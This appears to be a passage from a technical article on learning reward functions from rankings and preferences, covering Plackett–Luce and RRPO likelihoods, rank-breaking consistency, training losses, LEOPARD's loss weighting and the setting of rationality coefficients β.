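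Another comparison is with a person who picks the worst trajectory directly, by a Boltzmann choice on negative reward. This gives three possible values for the probability of the same order, with β = 1:

| Reward gap | RRPO product | Plackett–Luce | Direct choice of the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.60 |

Widening the gap from 2 to 5 multiplies the RRPO value by more than 160,000 but does not quite double the Plackett–Luce value. RRPO counts one demonstration as a hundred independent wins, so it could outweigh many real human comparisons. It is hard to tell from these numbers how much this affects LEOPARD, because Brown and colleagues normalise the loss across data sources during training. Both values also describe an order that the developer assumed, not a judgement that anyone made.

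Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they have done little to investigate RRPO's theoretical properties, but expect it to inherit many from reward-rational choice and Plackett–Luce. When choice sets overlap without nesting, RRPO lacks the most basic of these properties, that the probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1. Their simulated preferences were pairwise, so this problem affected only the demonstrations.

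### Fitting to unlimited worst-of-three answers

This likelihood has the wrong values, but it might still lead to the right rewards. To check, suppose that an unlimited number of people each name the worst of a, b and c, and that their answers follow Plackett–Luce with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. They would name c 70.19% of the time, b 24.47% and a 5.34%.

RRPO turns each answer into two pairwise factors. An answer that names b as the worst produces one factor for a over b and another for c over b. A factor for a over b appears in 24.47% of answers and a factor for b over a in 5.34%, while answers that name c produce no factor for this pair. The best-fitting odds of a over b are 24.47 to 5.34, or 4.58 to 1. The fitted gap between a and b is the logarithm of 4.58, which is 1.52, when it should be 1. For b and c, the odds are 70.19 to 24.47, which gives a gap of 1.05. The gap between a and c is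 2.58, the sum of the other two apart from rounding, so a single set of rewards fits all three pairs and maximises the likelihood. In general, each item's fitted reward is minus the logarithm of how often people name it as the worst, plus a constant.

The bias arises because the answers show the order of a and b only in rankings where one of them comes last. Under Plackett–Luce, the true odds of a over b are 4.58 to 1 in those rankings but 2.72 to 1 across all rankings.

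The fitted rewards still rank the three items correctly, but one gap is now almost one and a half times the other. Changing β cannot correct this, because β scales every gap by the same factor. The error matters when an agent must choose between getting b for certain and a gamble between a and c. Under the true rewards, the gamble is worth taking if the chance of getting a is above 50%, but an agent using the fitted rewards will accept it at anything above 41%.

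If people instead choose the worst item directly, with probabilities proportional to exp(−β·r), they name c 66.5% of the time, b 24.5% and a 9.0%. The odds between neighbouring items are then 2.72 to 1, so both fitted gaps are exactly 1 and the bias disappears, even though the RRPO value for c being worst is still wrong (0.644 instead of 0.665).

So RRPO is biased here if people rank the items from the top and then report the last one, but not if they look for the worst item from the start. A labeller who is only asked "Which of these is worst?" may well do the latter, but this is an empirical question.

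### Which splittings are consistent

RRPO is a form of rank-breaking, which splits a ranking or partial order into smaller comparisons and treats them as independent. Most research on rank-breaking concerns splitting into pairs. The main requirement is consistency, which means that the estimates converge on the true rewards as the data grow without limit.

Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues proved in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* that if people provide full rankings, the simplest method, using every pair in every ranking, is consistent under Plackett–Luce. The pairs in one ranking aren't independent, but each ranking shows the order of every pair, and across all rankings the odds of that order are the Bradley–Terry odds. Using only the pairs that include one of the top k items is also consistent.

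Using only neighbouring pairs, such as first against second and second against third, gives inconsistent estimates unless all the items are equally good. RRPO has the same bias if the code leaves out the implied relation between a and c. With unlimited rankings from the running example, the fitted gaps are then about 0.76 and 0.84 instead of 1.

Azari Soufiani and colleagues also tested the methods in simulations with up to 1,000 rankings of synthetic items. Using all pairs gave estimates about as accurate as those from the standard maximum-likelihood algorithm, with much less computation, while using neighbouring pairs gave clearly worse estimates. On real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, neighbouring pairs again did worst and the maximum-likelihood algorithm did best. The researchers attributed this to Plackett–Luce describing those data poorly.

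Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, showed that under Plackett–Luce a splitting is consistent if and only if, whenever it compares the item in some position with any lower item, it compares that item with every lower item. Splitting a choice of the best of three into the pairs a over b and a over c is therefore consistent, since the pairs compare the top item with everything below it. (Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, use this splitting in an algorithm that searches for the best item.) Splitting a choice of the worst of three is not consistent, because it compares the first item with the third but not with the second.

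The rule reverses if the noise follows a flipped Gumbel distribution, which has its longer tail on the low side. This corresponds to a labeller who repeatedly removes the worst remaining item. A consistent splitting must then compare an item with everything above it. Naming the worst item now satisfies the rule and naming the best does not, which agrees with the worst-of-three calculation.

With normally distributed noise, as in Thurstone's original model, splitting a ranking into pairs is consistent only if it uses every pair of positions. A best-of-three or worst-of-three answer doesn't give the order of every pair, so neither can be safely split. Normal and Gumbel noise are hard to distinguish using pairwise data, but the choice between them affects whether larger judgements can be safely split into pairs.

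### Repairing a naive splitting

Partial orders are harder to split than full rankings because the order of some pairs is unknown. Khetan and Oh address this by looking for separators. A separator is an item whose order relative to every other item is known and which ranks above at least one of them.

They give an example with six items, in which a is above b and d, b is above c, both c and d are above e, and e is above f. The order implies 13 pairwise relations, and a naive splitting would weight them all equally. Only a and e are separators. Item b isn't one because its position relative to d is unknown, and f isn't one because it has nothing below it. A consistent splitting keeps the five pairs in which a ranks above another item and the pair in which e ranks above f, and discards the other seven.

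All the pairs from one separator must also have the same weight, or the estimates become inconsistent again. Weights can differ between separators without affecting consistency, but some choices give more accurate estimates than others. Khetan and Oh recommend a weight of 1/(κ − p) for a separator in position p out of κ items. In the example, each of a's five pairs has a weight of 1/5 and e's only pair has a weight of 1, so each separator has a total weight of 1 however many items are below it. This makes sense because a's five wins all depend on the same random placement of a. In simulations where people ranked their favourites in order, this weighting was as accurate as maximum likelihood, and equal weights for all pairs were less accurate.

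A developer could use the same idea to repair RRPO by dropping the factors for b, c and d and keeping those for a and e, without any extra weights. The factors for a and e are safe to keep because each is the exact Plackett–Luce probability of the next choice, given everything ranked above it. The bias comes from the other three factors, since d's choice set overlaps with those of b and c.

The repair discards information, sometimes all of it. In a worst-of-three order, a and b are unranked against each other and c has nothing below it, so there are no separators. Under Plackett–Luce, the order therefore contains no pairwise comparison that is safe to use.

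### Trading accuracy for computation

Khetan and Oh calculate that when each person names the item in position p and the items above it, splitting removes a factor of (p − 1)! from the computation, but the squared error may be up to about p times as large, ignoring logarithmic terms. Splitting therefore seems worthwhile when p is large and data are cheap, but not for a developer who pays for every label.

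Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank*, offer a compromise. They divide the items into ranked groups, leaving the order inside each group unknown, and work out the exact probability that everyone in one group ranks above everyone in the lower groups. For a group of m items, the calculation has m! terms. The developer picks a limit M and uses only groups of up to M items. The estimates are consistent under Plackett–Luce as long as M is large enough to include at least one group. The log-likelihood is also concave in the rewards, so if each item has its own adjustable reward, a search can't get stuck on a false peak. (A neural network loses this guarantee.)

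At M = 2, the worst-of-three answer becomes usable, and its two terms are the probabilities of the two linear extensions, which add up to 0.702. In an example where the groups contain one item, then two, then three and so on, the bound on the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/M while the computation grows in proportion to M!. Going from M = 1 to M = 3 would cut the error bound to a third but take about six times as much computation.

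Leaving out the order inside a group can lose little information. Khetan and Oh took 5,000 people's rankings of ten types of sushi and kept only which m types were in each person's top group. For m up to 6, their estimates were as good as those from a method that also used the order inside the top group.

They also found that naive splitting, which uses every visible pair, including the ones that cause bias, can give a smaller error when data are scarce, because the extra pairs reduce random variation by more than they add in bias. This advantage disappears as the data grow, since the bias does not shrink. RRPO's extra factors may help small projects for the same reason, although nobody seems to have tested this.

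For the orders that LEOPARD uses, the factorial cost is avoidable altogether. Suppose every item in an upper group T has to arrive before every item in a lower group B. The first arrival in B has an exponential distribution that depends only on B's total weight W. Once that time is fixed, the items in T beat it independently of one another. Averaging over the time gives

P(T above B) = average, over u spread evenly between 0 and 1, of the product of (1 − u^(w/W)) over every item in T

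where w is the weight of the item in question. For the worst-of-three order, this is the average of (1 − u^7.39)·(1 − u^2.72), which is 0.702, as it should be. A computer can approximate the average on a grid of a few hundred values of u, so a group of 100 trajectories takes tens of thousands of simple operations instead of 100! terms.

Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so the comparison starts afresh after each group has arrived, and the exact probability of several ranked groups is a product of such terms, one for each group except the last. For example, the likelihood needs only two terms if positive demonstrations rank above agent trajectories, which rank above negative demonstrations, with no ranking within either set of demonstrations. If the developer believes instead that people pick out the worst behaviour directly, a single negative demonstration needs only one Boltzmann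 choice on negated reward, from a set containing the demonstration and every trajectory ranked above it.

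## Turning the likelihood into a training loss

The likelihood of a large dataset is a product of many probabilities below 1, so it becomes too small to compute with. A thousand judgements that each have probability 1/2 have a joint probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, close to the smallest number that standard double-precision arithmetic can represent. Developers therefore take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and reverse the sign so that a better fit gives a smaller number. This negative log-likelihood is the training loss. The rewards that minimise it also maximise the likelihood.

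### Cross-entropy for pairs and larger choices

For a single preference of a over b, the loss is

−log P(a over b) = log[1 + exp(−β·(r(a) − r(b)))]

Let a, b and c have rewards 2, 1 and 0 again, with β = 1. A labeller who prefers a to b adds 0.31 to the loss, and one who prefers b to a adds 1.31. If a and b had equal rewards, either answer would add log 2, or 0.69. (All logarithms here are natural.)

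This is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for binary classifiers. Let y be 1 if the labeller prefers a and 0 otherwise, and let p be the predicted probability that the labeller prefers a. The loss is −[y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)], and only one of its two terms is non-zero for each label. Fitting a reward model to pairs is therefore ordinary classification, except that the network scores each item separately and the prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores.

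The same formula can handle ties. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) set y to 0.5 when a person has no preference, as did Ibarz and colleagues. The loss for a tie is 0.69 if the two rewards are equal, 0.81 if they differ by 1 and 1.13 if they differ by 2, so minimizing it moves the rewards closer together.

If a labeller picks x from a larger set S, the loss is

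−log P(x from S) = log[sum of exp(β·r(y)) over every y in S] − β·r(x)

This is softmax cross-entropy, the standard loss for a classifier with many classes. In the running example, the loss is 0.41 for picking a from all three items, 1.41 for picking b and 2.41 for picking c. The loss for a full ranking is the sum over its successive choices, so the ranking a, b, c has a loss of 0.41 + 0.31 = 0.72. RRPO sums one softmax term for each item that has something ranked below it, even for orders where the product of its factors isn't the exact probability.

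### The gradient

Gradient descent changes the model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Write ∇r(x) for the gradient of x's reward with respect to the parameters. Differentiating the logarithm of the sum gives β times a weighted average of the gradients ∇r(y), where each weight is exp(β·r(y)) divided by the total, which is P(y from S). The downhill direction is therefore

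β · [∇r(x) − sum of P(y from S)·∇r(y) over every y in S]

Training raises the reward of the chosen item and lowers the reward of each item in the set, including the chosen one, in proportion to its predicted probability.

Suppose each item has its own adjustable reward, and a labeller picks b from all three. The update direction is +0.76 for b, −0.67 for a and −0.09 for c. The reward for a falls most because the model gave it the highest probability. With a step size of 0.1, the rewards for a, b and c become 1.93, 1.08 and −0.01, and the predicted probability of b rises from 0.24 to 0.27. The three changes add up to zero, so the average reward stays the same. In a neural network the items share parameters, so a step that raises b's reward may also raise the rewards of similar items.

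For a pair, the gradient of the loss with respect to each reward has magnitude β·(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the labeller's choice. At β = 1 and a reward gap of 5, this magnitude is 0.007 for a correct choice, which widens the gap, and 0.993 for a misclick, which narrows it. One misclick therefore cancels about 148 correct choices, the same ratio of errors to correct choices that the model predicts at that gap. If the real error rate is higher, the fitted gap shrinks until the predicted and observed rates agree.

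For a fixed β, the loss is convex in the rewards, because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex and the other term is linear. The loss is also convex in the parameters if the reward is linear in them, as when each item has its own reward or the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Gradient descent then can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global. The same is true of the RRPO loss. Convexity fails if the reward is a neural network, or if training adjusts β and the rewards together, since the loss then depends on their product. Even a convex loss may have no minimum at finite parameter values, which is common when data are sparse.

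### Computing the loss of a ranking safely

Code that calculates the exponentials directly will often fail. In single precision, exp(s) overflows when s is above about 88.7, and a 1,000-step trajectory with a reward of 0.1 per step has s = 100 at β = 1. Subtracting a constant from every score prevents the overflow without changing the loss, but using one constant for the whole ranking can make the worst items' scores so negative that their exponentials all round to zero.

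A running total of logarithms avoids both problems. Let s₁ to s_K be the values of β·r for the K items, ordered from best to worst.

1. Set L to s_K and the loss to 0.
2. Working up from item K − 1 to item 1, replace L with max(L, sᵢ) + log(1 + exp(−|L − sᵢ|)), and then add L − sᵢ to the loss.

After each update, L is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the scores of item i and every item ranked below it. No exponent is positive, so no exponential can overflow. With scores 2, 1 and 0, L starts at 0 and rises to 1.31 at b, which adds 0.31 to the loss. At a, L rises to 2.41, which adds 0.41, for the expected total of 0.72. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same loss.

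The procedure takes only K − 1 updates. For demonstrations ranked above a pool of agent trajectories, a developer can calculate L once for the pool and combine it separately with each demonstration's score.

### One ranking or many pairs

A ranking of K items contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and a developer can fit a reward model to either the whole ranking or all of its pairs. Much of the early work with neural networks used pairs. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which learns a reward function from ranked demonstrations that may all be poor. T-REX picks two demonstrations at random, takes a random clip from each and labels the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration as better. In experiments with simulated robots, it trained on 5,000 pairs of 50-step clips from 9 to 40 demonstrations.

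Twelve demonstrations contain only 66 pairs of full trajectories, so using clips provides far more training examples. But some labels will be wrong, because parts of a bad run can be better than parts of a good one. Brown, Goo and colleagues argue that the large number of pairs also helps prevent overfitting. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration look optimal, but it can't explain why one demonstration ranks above another.

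OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 language model trained to follow instructions, also relied on pairs. Its developers collected rankings of K responses and split each into all its pairs, according to *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023). Zhu and colleagues compare this method with fitting the full ranking. If labellers follow Plackett–Luce and the reward is a weighted sum of known features, both methods are consistent, but the full-ranking loss is asymptotically more efficient, meaning its estimates vary less when the dataset is large.

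Zhu and colleagues' results for finite datasets seem to favour pairs, because the error bound for the ranking loss contains an extra factor of K². They attribute this factor to a loose analysis, so the bounds don't show which method is better on small datasets.

The theorem doesn't give a single figure for the advantage, but we can calculate it in the simplest case, where many people rank the same K items, all the items have the same true reward, and each item has its own adjustable reward. Using all pairs then gives estimates whose variance is proportional to 4(K + 1)/(3K). With the ranking loss, the variance is proportional to K − 1 divided by the sum of (1 − 1/m) for m from 2 to K.

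| Items per ranking | Extra variance from using all pairs | Factor by which pairs overcount the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 1.33 |
| 5 | 9% | 2.00 |
| 7 | 12% | 2.67 |

The extra variance is at most a third for rankings of any length. Long rankings are also hard for people to produce, and Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to have people rank no more than seven options. Splitting a human labeller's full ranking into all its pairs therefore probably wastes little data.

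The overcounting in the last column could matter more. The pairwise loss treats K(K − 1)/2 dependent comparisons as independent, so it overstates the evidence in a ranking of seven items by a factor of 2.67. This makes no difference if every ranking has the same length and there is no other feedback. If the dataset also contains separate comparisons or demonstrations, the rankings will have too much influence. In this simple case, multiplying each pair's loss by 3/(K + 1) corrects the problem.

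Pairwise comparisons remain the default for language models. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry loss as the default objective for pairwise data in RLHF. For rankings, the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists both Plackett–Luce and splitting the ranking into pairs. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) calls models of this family "pervasive" in the later stages of language-model training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, also uses the pairwise loss. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) derives DPO from a two-item Plackett–Luce likelihood. Each response's reward is a scaled log-ratio of its probabilities under the trained model and a reference model.

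In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) compared the two losses directly. They asked a vision-language model to rank three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by progress on a task. One reward model used the Plackett–Luce loss and another used the Bradley–Terry loss on all the implied pairs, with the same ranking sizes and number of queries. They conclude that Plackett–Luce trained the robot as effectively as the split pairs did, as one would expect if the difference in efficiency is small. They also cite work by Lee, Yi and Oh in which splitting the rankings was faster and gave better results than Plackett–Luce on the same feedback.

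A ranking loss can also train a reward model on how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* (2025) applies Plackett–Luce to a list of comparisons, ordered from the strongest preference to the weakest, with an artificial anchor of score 0 at the bottom. Suppose the score of a comparison is the reward gap between its winner and its loser. If a labeller's preference for a over c seems stronger than the preference for a over b, the list is (a over c), (a over b), anchor, and the scores in the running example are 2, 1 and 0. A negative score would place a comparison below the anchor, so the loss penalises both rewards that contradict a preference and rewards that put the strengths in the wrong order. With only one comparison above the anchor, the loss reduces to Bradley–Terry.

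### Ranking mean squared error

A loss can also be defined without a likelihood. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, ask people to rate trajectories one at a time, for example as bad (0), neutral (1) or good (2). At each training step, their method, R4, samples one trajectory from each rating class and ranks the samples by predicted reward, with 0 for the lowest. The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted ranks and the ratings. If three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67.

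Ordinary ranks change only when two items swap places, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere. Kharyal and colleagues replace them with soft ranks, which change gradually with the rewards. In the quadratic version of the sorting method they use, a smoothing setting of 2 turns rewards of 2, 1 and 0 into soft ranks of 1.5, 1 and 0.5. If the ratings are also 2, 1 and 0, the loss is 0.17. If the rewards keep this order and each gap between neighbouring rewards is at least as large as the smoothing setting, the soft ranks equal the ordinary ranks and the loss is zero.

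Kharyal and colleagues assume that the ratings contain no errors, the model can represent the true reward, and the soft ranks are exact. They prove that the reward functions that minimise this loss are then exactly those that correctly order every pair of trajectories from different classes. The result still holds, for a slightly relaxed minimum, if the soft ranks are a little off. With three classes, each can be off by up to 0.45.

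The guarantee covers only the order of the rewards. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and rewards of 200, 1 and 0 both have zero loss at a smoothing setting of 1, although they imply very different choices between gambles. A Boltzmann-rational likelihood can distinguish them by how often people make mistakes, but ranking mean squared error has no model of mistakes and no β. Ranking mean squared error is therefore a reasonable choice when the order is reliable and the size of the gaps is unimportant. It also gives no principled way to weigh a rating against another type of feedback, such as a demonstration.

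Kharyal and colleagues compare R4 with an earlier loss for ratings and with several methods that learn from pairwise preferences. The first comparison isolates the effect of the loss, since both methods train on the same ratings, including ratings from eight human participants. The second changes both the loss and the type of feedback. Plackett–Luce trained on the same ratings would be a more informative baseline, since one trajectory from each rating class already makes a full ranking.

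### How LEOPARD weights and stops its training

LEOPARD minimises the RRPO loss plus a smoothness penalty. Brown and colleagues draw separate batches from the preferences, the positive demonstrations, the negative demonstrations and the agent's trajectories, so they need a rule for combining the sources.

For each source, Brown and colleagues add up the time steps in every item that has something ranked below it. They divide the batch's loss by this total, then weight the sources by the corresponding totals for the whole dataset. A thousand preferences between 32-step clips contribute 32,000 steps, and one 1,000-step positive demonstration contributes 1,000, so the weights are 97% and 3%. The number of agent trajectories grows during training, so they tie the weight of that source to the weight of another, such as the positive demonstrations. The weighting should reduce the problem of a single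 negative demonstration counting as a hundred independent wins, but it doesn't correct the likelihood. Multiplying a loss term by w has the same effect as including that judgement w times, so the weighted loss no longer measures the probability of the actual dataset.

The smoothness penalty is the average squared change in reward from one time step to the next, over all full trajectories. A four-step trajectory with rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 3 has the same total reward as one with 0.75 at every step, so the preference loss does not distinguish them, but the penalty is 3 for the first and 0 for the second. Brown and colleagues report that the penalty makes the rewards easier for the agent to learn from.

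Some tasks have rewards that change abruptly. In Cliff Walking, the true reward is −1 for an ordinary step and −100 for a fall. A 250-step trajectory with one fall in the middle and no visit to the goal would have a penalty of about 79, far more than the loss from a typical preference. The penalty therefore favours a reward model that spreads the negative reward for a fall over the surrounding steps, or one with smaller rewards overall.

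It also means β matters even when all the feedback is of one type. Halving the rewards and doubling β leaves the likelihood unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter. Knox and colleagues note more generally that scaling the reward can affect any additional loss terms, whereas changing β affects only the preference probabilities.

Brown and colleagues stop training the reward model when the loss changes by less than 10% three steps in a row. They also limit training to 256 passes through the smallest data source, though it rarely reaches this limit. They chose a stopping rule over a fixed number of steps because the mix of demonstrations and preferences changes from one round to the next. Demonstrations are easy to separate from the agent's behaviour and quickly lead to overfitting, while preferences take longer to learn. A loss that is still falling by 5% per step also triggers the rule,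 so training will often stop well before the loss reaches its minimum. The rule uses only the training loss, so it can't detect overfitting directly.

### What a loss below log 2 guarantees

Brown and colleagues prove that a low enough RRPO loss forces the reward model to agree with every ranked pair. Suppose the total loss is at most ε, and an order with coefficient β ranks x above y. Then

r(x) − r(y) ≥ −(1/β)·log(e^ε − 1)

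The proof is short. Every term in the loss is at least zero, so x's term can't exceed ε. That term is at least log[1 + exp(β·(r(y) − r(x)))], because y is in x's choice set, and rearranging gives the bound. If ε is below log 2, then e^ε − 1 is below 1, its logarithm is negative and the reward gap must be positive. (The published theorem has a strict inequality, which fails for a single pair with equal rewards, where the loss is exactly log 2.)

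A loss below log 2 guarantees that the rewards order the items correctly, but rewards can order them correctly even when the loss is higher. In the running example, the rewards order all three items correctly, but the ranking a, b, c has a loss of 0.72, just above log 2 (about 0.69). With β = 2 and the same rewards, the loss is 0.27.

The threshold is for the total loss, so it becomes harder to meet as the data grow. Take 1,000 pairwise preferences between different items, each with a true gap of β·(r(x) − r(y)) = 2. Boltzmann-rational labellers pick the better item 88% of the time, so about 119 of the answers will be wrong. At the true rewards, the expected loss per pair is

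0.881 × 0.127 + 0.119 × 2.127 = 0.365

and the expected total is about 365, more than 500 times the threshold. Even if all 1,000 answers happened to be correct, the loss at the true rewards would be 127.

To bring the total loss below log 2 with equal gaps, the model would need a gap of about 7.3 in favour of the chosen item in every pair, including the 119 where the labeller chose the worse one. The guarantee would therefore apply only to a model that had fitted the noise. If two labellers disagree about the same pair, the guarantee can never apply, because their two answers together add at least 2·log 2 to the loss whatever the rewards are.

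LEOPARD's normalised training loss can't replace the total loss. An average of 0.365 per pair is well below log 2, yet the rewards that produce it conflict with 119 of the answers. Equal rewards give an average of log 2 on pairwise data, so an average below that shows only that the model predicts better than a coin flip. The theorem is most useful for a small set of reliable rankings, where a developer could instead count the pairs the model gets wrong.

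### Why Brown and colleagues rejected two simpler losses

The theorem helps explain why Brown and colleagues treat each demonstration as a separate choice. The two group approaches described earlier, which they call "sum of choices" (picking any demonstration over the agent's trajectories) and "choose the best average" (comparing the groups' average rewards), have no such guarantee. Both also need a separate term for the ranking among the demonstrations.

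In the earlier example, the reward model gave a reward of 5 to C, an excellent demonstration, −2 to B, a mediocre one, and 0 to A, the agent's trajectory, which is worse than both. With β = 1, the ranking term is only 0.001. Sum of choices adds 0.007 and choose the best average adds 0.201, so both total losses are far below log 2 even though the model ranks B below A. Under RRPO, B has its own term, which is 2.13, and the total can't fall below log 2 until B's reward is higher than A's.

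The two group losses also put no limit on how wrong B's reward can be. Lowering it to −1,000 barely changes the sum-of-choices loss and leaves the average unchanged if C's reward is raised to 1,003.

Dropping the ranking term would not fix sum of choices, because its gradient reinforces whatever order the demonstrations start in. Suppose random initialisation gives two unranked demonstrations rewards of 1 and 0, and the agent's only trajectory has a reward of 0. Under sum of choices, the gradient pushes the first demonstration's reward up by 0.15 and the second's by 0.06, so the gap between them widens. Under choose the best average, it pushes both up by 0.19, so the gap stays the same. Under RRPO, it pushes the first up by 0.27 and the second by 0.50, so the gap narrows.

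## Setting the rationality coefficients

Every likelihood-based loss described so far contains β, which the developer must set. The usual default is 1, and whether this is harmless depends on the other terms in the training loss and the number of feedback sources.

### One coefficient only sets the units

Doubling β and halving every reward leaves the likelihood unchanged, because β appears only in the products β·r(x). Suppose a beats b in 30 of 40 comparisons. The best fit puts the probability that a beats b at 0.75, which requires β·(r(a) − r(b)) = log 3, or about 1.10. The fitted reward gap is therefore 1.10 at β = 1, 0.55 at β = 2 and 11 at β = 0.1. More comparisons can't distinguish these fits, because all three make the same predictions. With one source of feedback and nothing else in the loss, fixing β at 1 requires no data and doesn't make the fit worse.

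This changes if another part of the loss depends on the size of the rewards. For example, if g is the reward gap between a and b, and we add a penalty of 5g² to the total loss for the 40 comparisons, the loss is lowest when β·(30 − 40p) = 10g, where p is the fitted probability that a wins.

| β | Fitted gap | Fitted win probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
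| 10 | 0.11 | 0.747 |

Every row uses the same data, but the predictions now differ. If s stands for β·g, the penalty is (5/β²)·s², so doubling β has the same effect on the predictions as cutting the penalty's weight to a quarter. A developer with one source of feedback can therefore leave β at 1 and tune only the weight.

A prior has the same effect, since a penalty of 5g² is equivalent to a normal prior on the gap with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.32. Limiting the rewards also has this effect. If a reward model can output only values between 0 and 1, the largest possible gap is 1, and at β = 1 the win probability cannot exceed 0.73. At β = 2, the same model can reach 0.75.

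### With two labellers, the ratio matters

Suppose two labellers judge the same pair many times, and one picks the better item 88% of the time and the other 73%. Their log-odds are about 2 and 1. Coefficients of 2 and 1 with a reward gap of 1 fit these answers, but so do 1 and 0.5 with a gap of 2, or 20 and 10 with a gap of 0.1. The answers determine only the ratio of the coefficients, which is about 2.

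*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato et al., 2023) turns this into an estimation procedure. The developer asks every labeller about the same pair and computes log(1/P − 1) for each labeller, where P is the share of that labeller's answers that favour the worse item. The result estimates the labeller's β multiplied by the pair's reward gap. The gap is the same for everyone, so the estimates are all on one scale. A developer who knows the gap can divide by it to get β itself.

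Getting the ratio wrong distorts the relative sizes of the gaps between fitted rewards. Let a, b and c have rewards 2, 1 and 0 again. A careful labeller with β = 2 compares only a with b, and a hasty one with β = 1 compares only b with c. If the developer sets β to 1 for both, the fitted gaps are 2 and 1, giving rewards of 3, 1 and 0. An agent using these rewards would give up a certain b for a gamble between a and c whenever the chance of a is above one in three, but under the true rewards the chance should be above one in two.

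The wrong rewards fit the answers perfectly, so a developer could not detect the mistake from these data. But if the careful labeller also compares b with c, they will pick b 88% of the time, compared with 73% for the hasty one, and the difference in reliability becomes visible. A developer who wants to fit the coefficients and the rewards together should therefore give labellers some pairs in common.

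The joint fit holds one coefficient at 1 and adjusts the others along with the rewards. It also requires assuming that at least one labeller does better than chance, because reversing the sign of every coefficient and every reward leaves the likelihood unchanged. The fit needs a lot of data. With 40 answers from each of the two labellers above, the estimated ratio of 2 has a standard error of about 0.9, which falls to about 0.17 with 1,000 answers each.

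Freedman and colleagues tested their procedure on two simulated teachers with coefficients of 0.01 and 1, scaling the estimates so that the larger was 1. They report a mean squared error of 0.061 over 100 simulations, which they call accurate, but this is a root-mean-square error of about 0.25. The scaling makes the better teacher's estimate exactly right in any run that ranks the two correctly, so most of the error probably comes from the teacher whose true coefficient is 0.01. The procedure seems able to identify the unreliable teacher but not to measure how unreliable they are.

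Freedman and colleagues' case study on COVID-19 vaccines shows how easy it is to get the units wrong. The "teachers" are tests, with coefficients of 0.36 for a symptom survey, 1.32 for an antigen test and 2.54 for a PCR test, based on published accuracy figures. When two options differ by 1 unit of reward, these coefficients make the tests right 59%, 79% and 93% of the time. But the case study puts having no symptoms 7.5 units above having a fever, and at that gap the survey is right 94% of the time and the antigen test 99.995%. They seem to have computed the coefficients on one reward scale and used them on another.

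A joint fit can also give a low β to someone who consistently wants something different from the majority, which treats their disagreement as carelessness. Freedman and colleagues assume that all teachers share one set of values. They also warn that estimated reliability could correlate with seniority, education or culture, so that a system queries some groups less often than others.

### Calibrating on a known reward

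A developer can avoid fitting β and the reward jointly by estimating β first. The developer gives a person a known reward function, asks for feedback that follows it, and chooses the β that makes this feedback most likely. They then hold that β fixed while learning an unknown reward from the same person. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) uses this method.

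Ghosal and colleagues run their main tests on a grid of 10 by 10 tiles in four colours, with a goal in the bottom-right corner that ends the episode. A reward function assigns a value to each colour. The four values form a vector of length 1, which fixes the scale of the rewards. They approximate the possible vectors by 1,000 candidates, so they can compute the exact probability of each candidate given the feedback and a uniform prior. The agent then maximises the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by these probabilities. They measure its regret on a scale where 0 means it does as well as with the true reward and 1 means it does no better than random behaviour.

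The simulated people gave demonstrations, compared pairs of trajectories, or chose when to stop the robot. To calibrate β, each person gave five pieces of feedback on each of four random reward functions. They then gave five more on the reward to be learned. Ghosal and colleagues compared the calibrated β with a default of 1 and with the true value.

For people who really were Boltzmann-rational, calibration worked about as well as knowing the true β. When the feedback was very noisy, so that the default of 1 was too high, calibration did much better than the default. When the default was too low, calibration made little difference to regret.

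The average calibration error was between 0.05 and 0.06 for all three types of feedback. That is small for a person with β = 1 but not for one with β = 0.1. Standard large-sample theory suggests that 20 comparisons can determine β only to within about a third of its value, even if the developer picks the most informative pairs. Each demonstration contains many choices, so the developer should need fewer of them.

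Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that calibration has a practical weakness, because it requires people to judge by a reward function they have been given. People can follow a table of tile values, but it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for a helpful or tactful reply. Even where a scoring rule exists, applying it may be easier or harder than judging by one's own standards, so the β from one task may not carry over to the other. Ghosal and colleagues note that a developer could instead fit β to feedback on an unknown reward by averaging over the possible rewards.

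### Why overestimating β did more harm

Suppose a labeller with β = 1 answers five questions, each with a true reward gap of 1. They should get about one in four wrong, so say they make one mistake. Compare the true reward function with a false one of the same overall size. The false one favours the wrong item by 0.2 in each of the four questions the labeller got right, and favours the labeller's choice by 1 in the question they got wrong.

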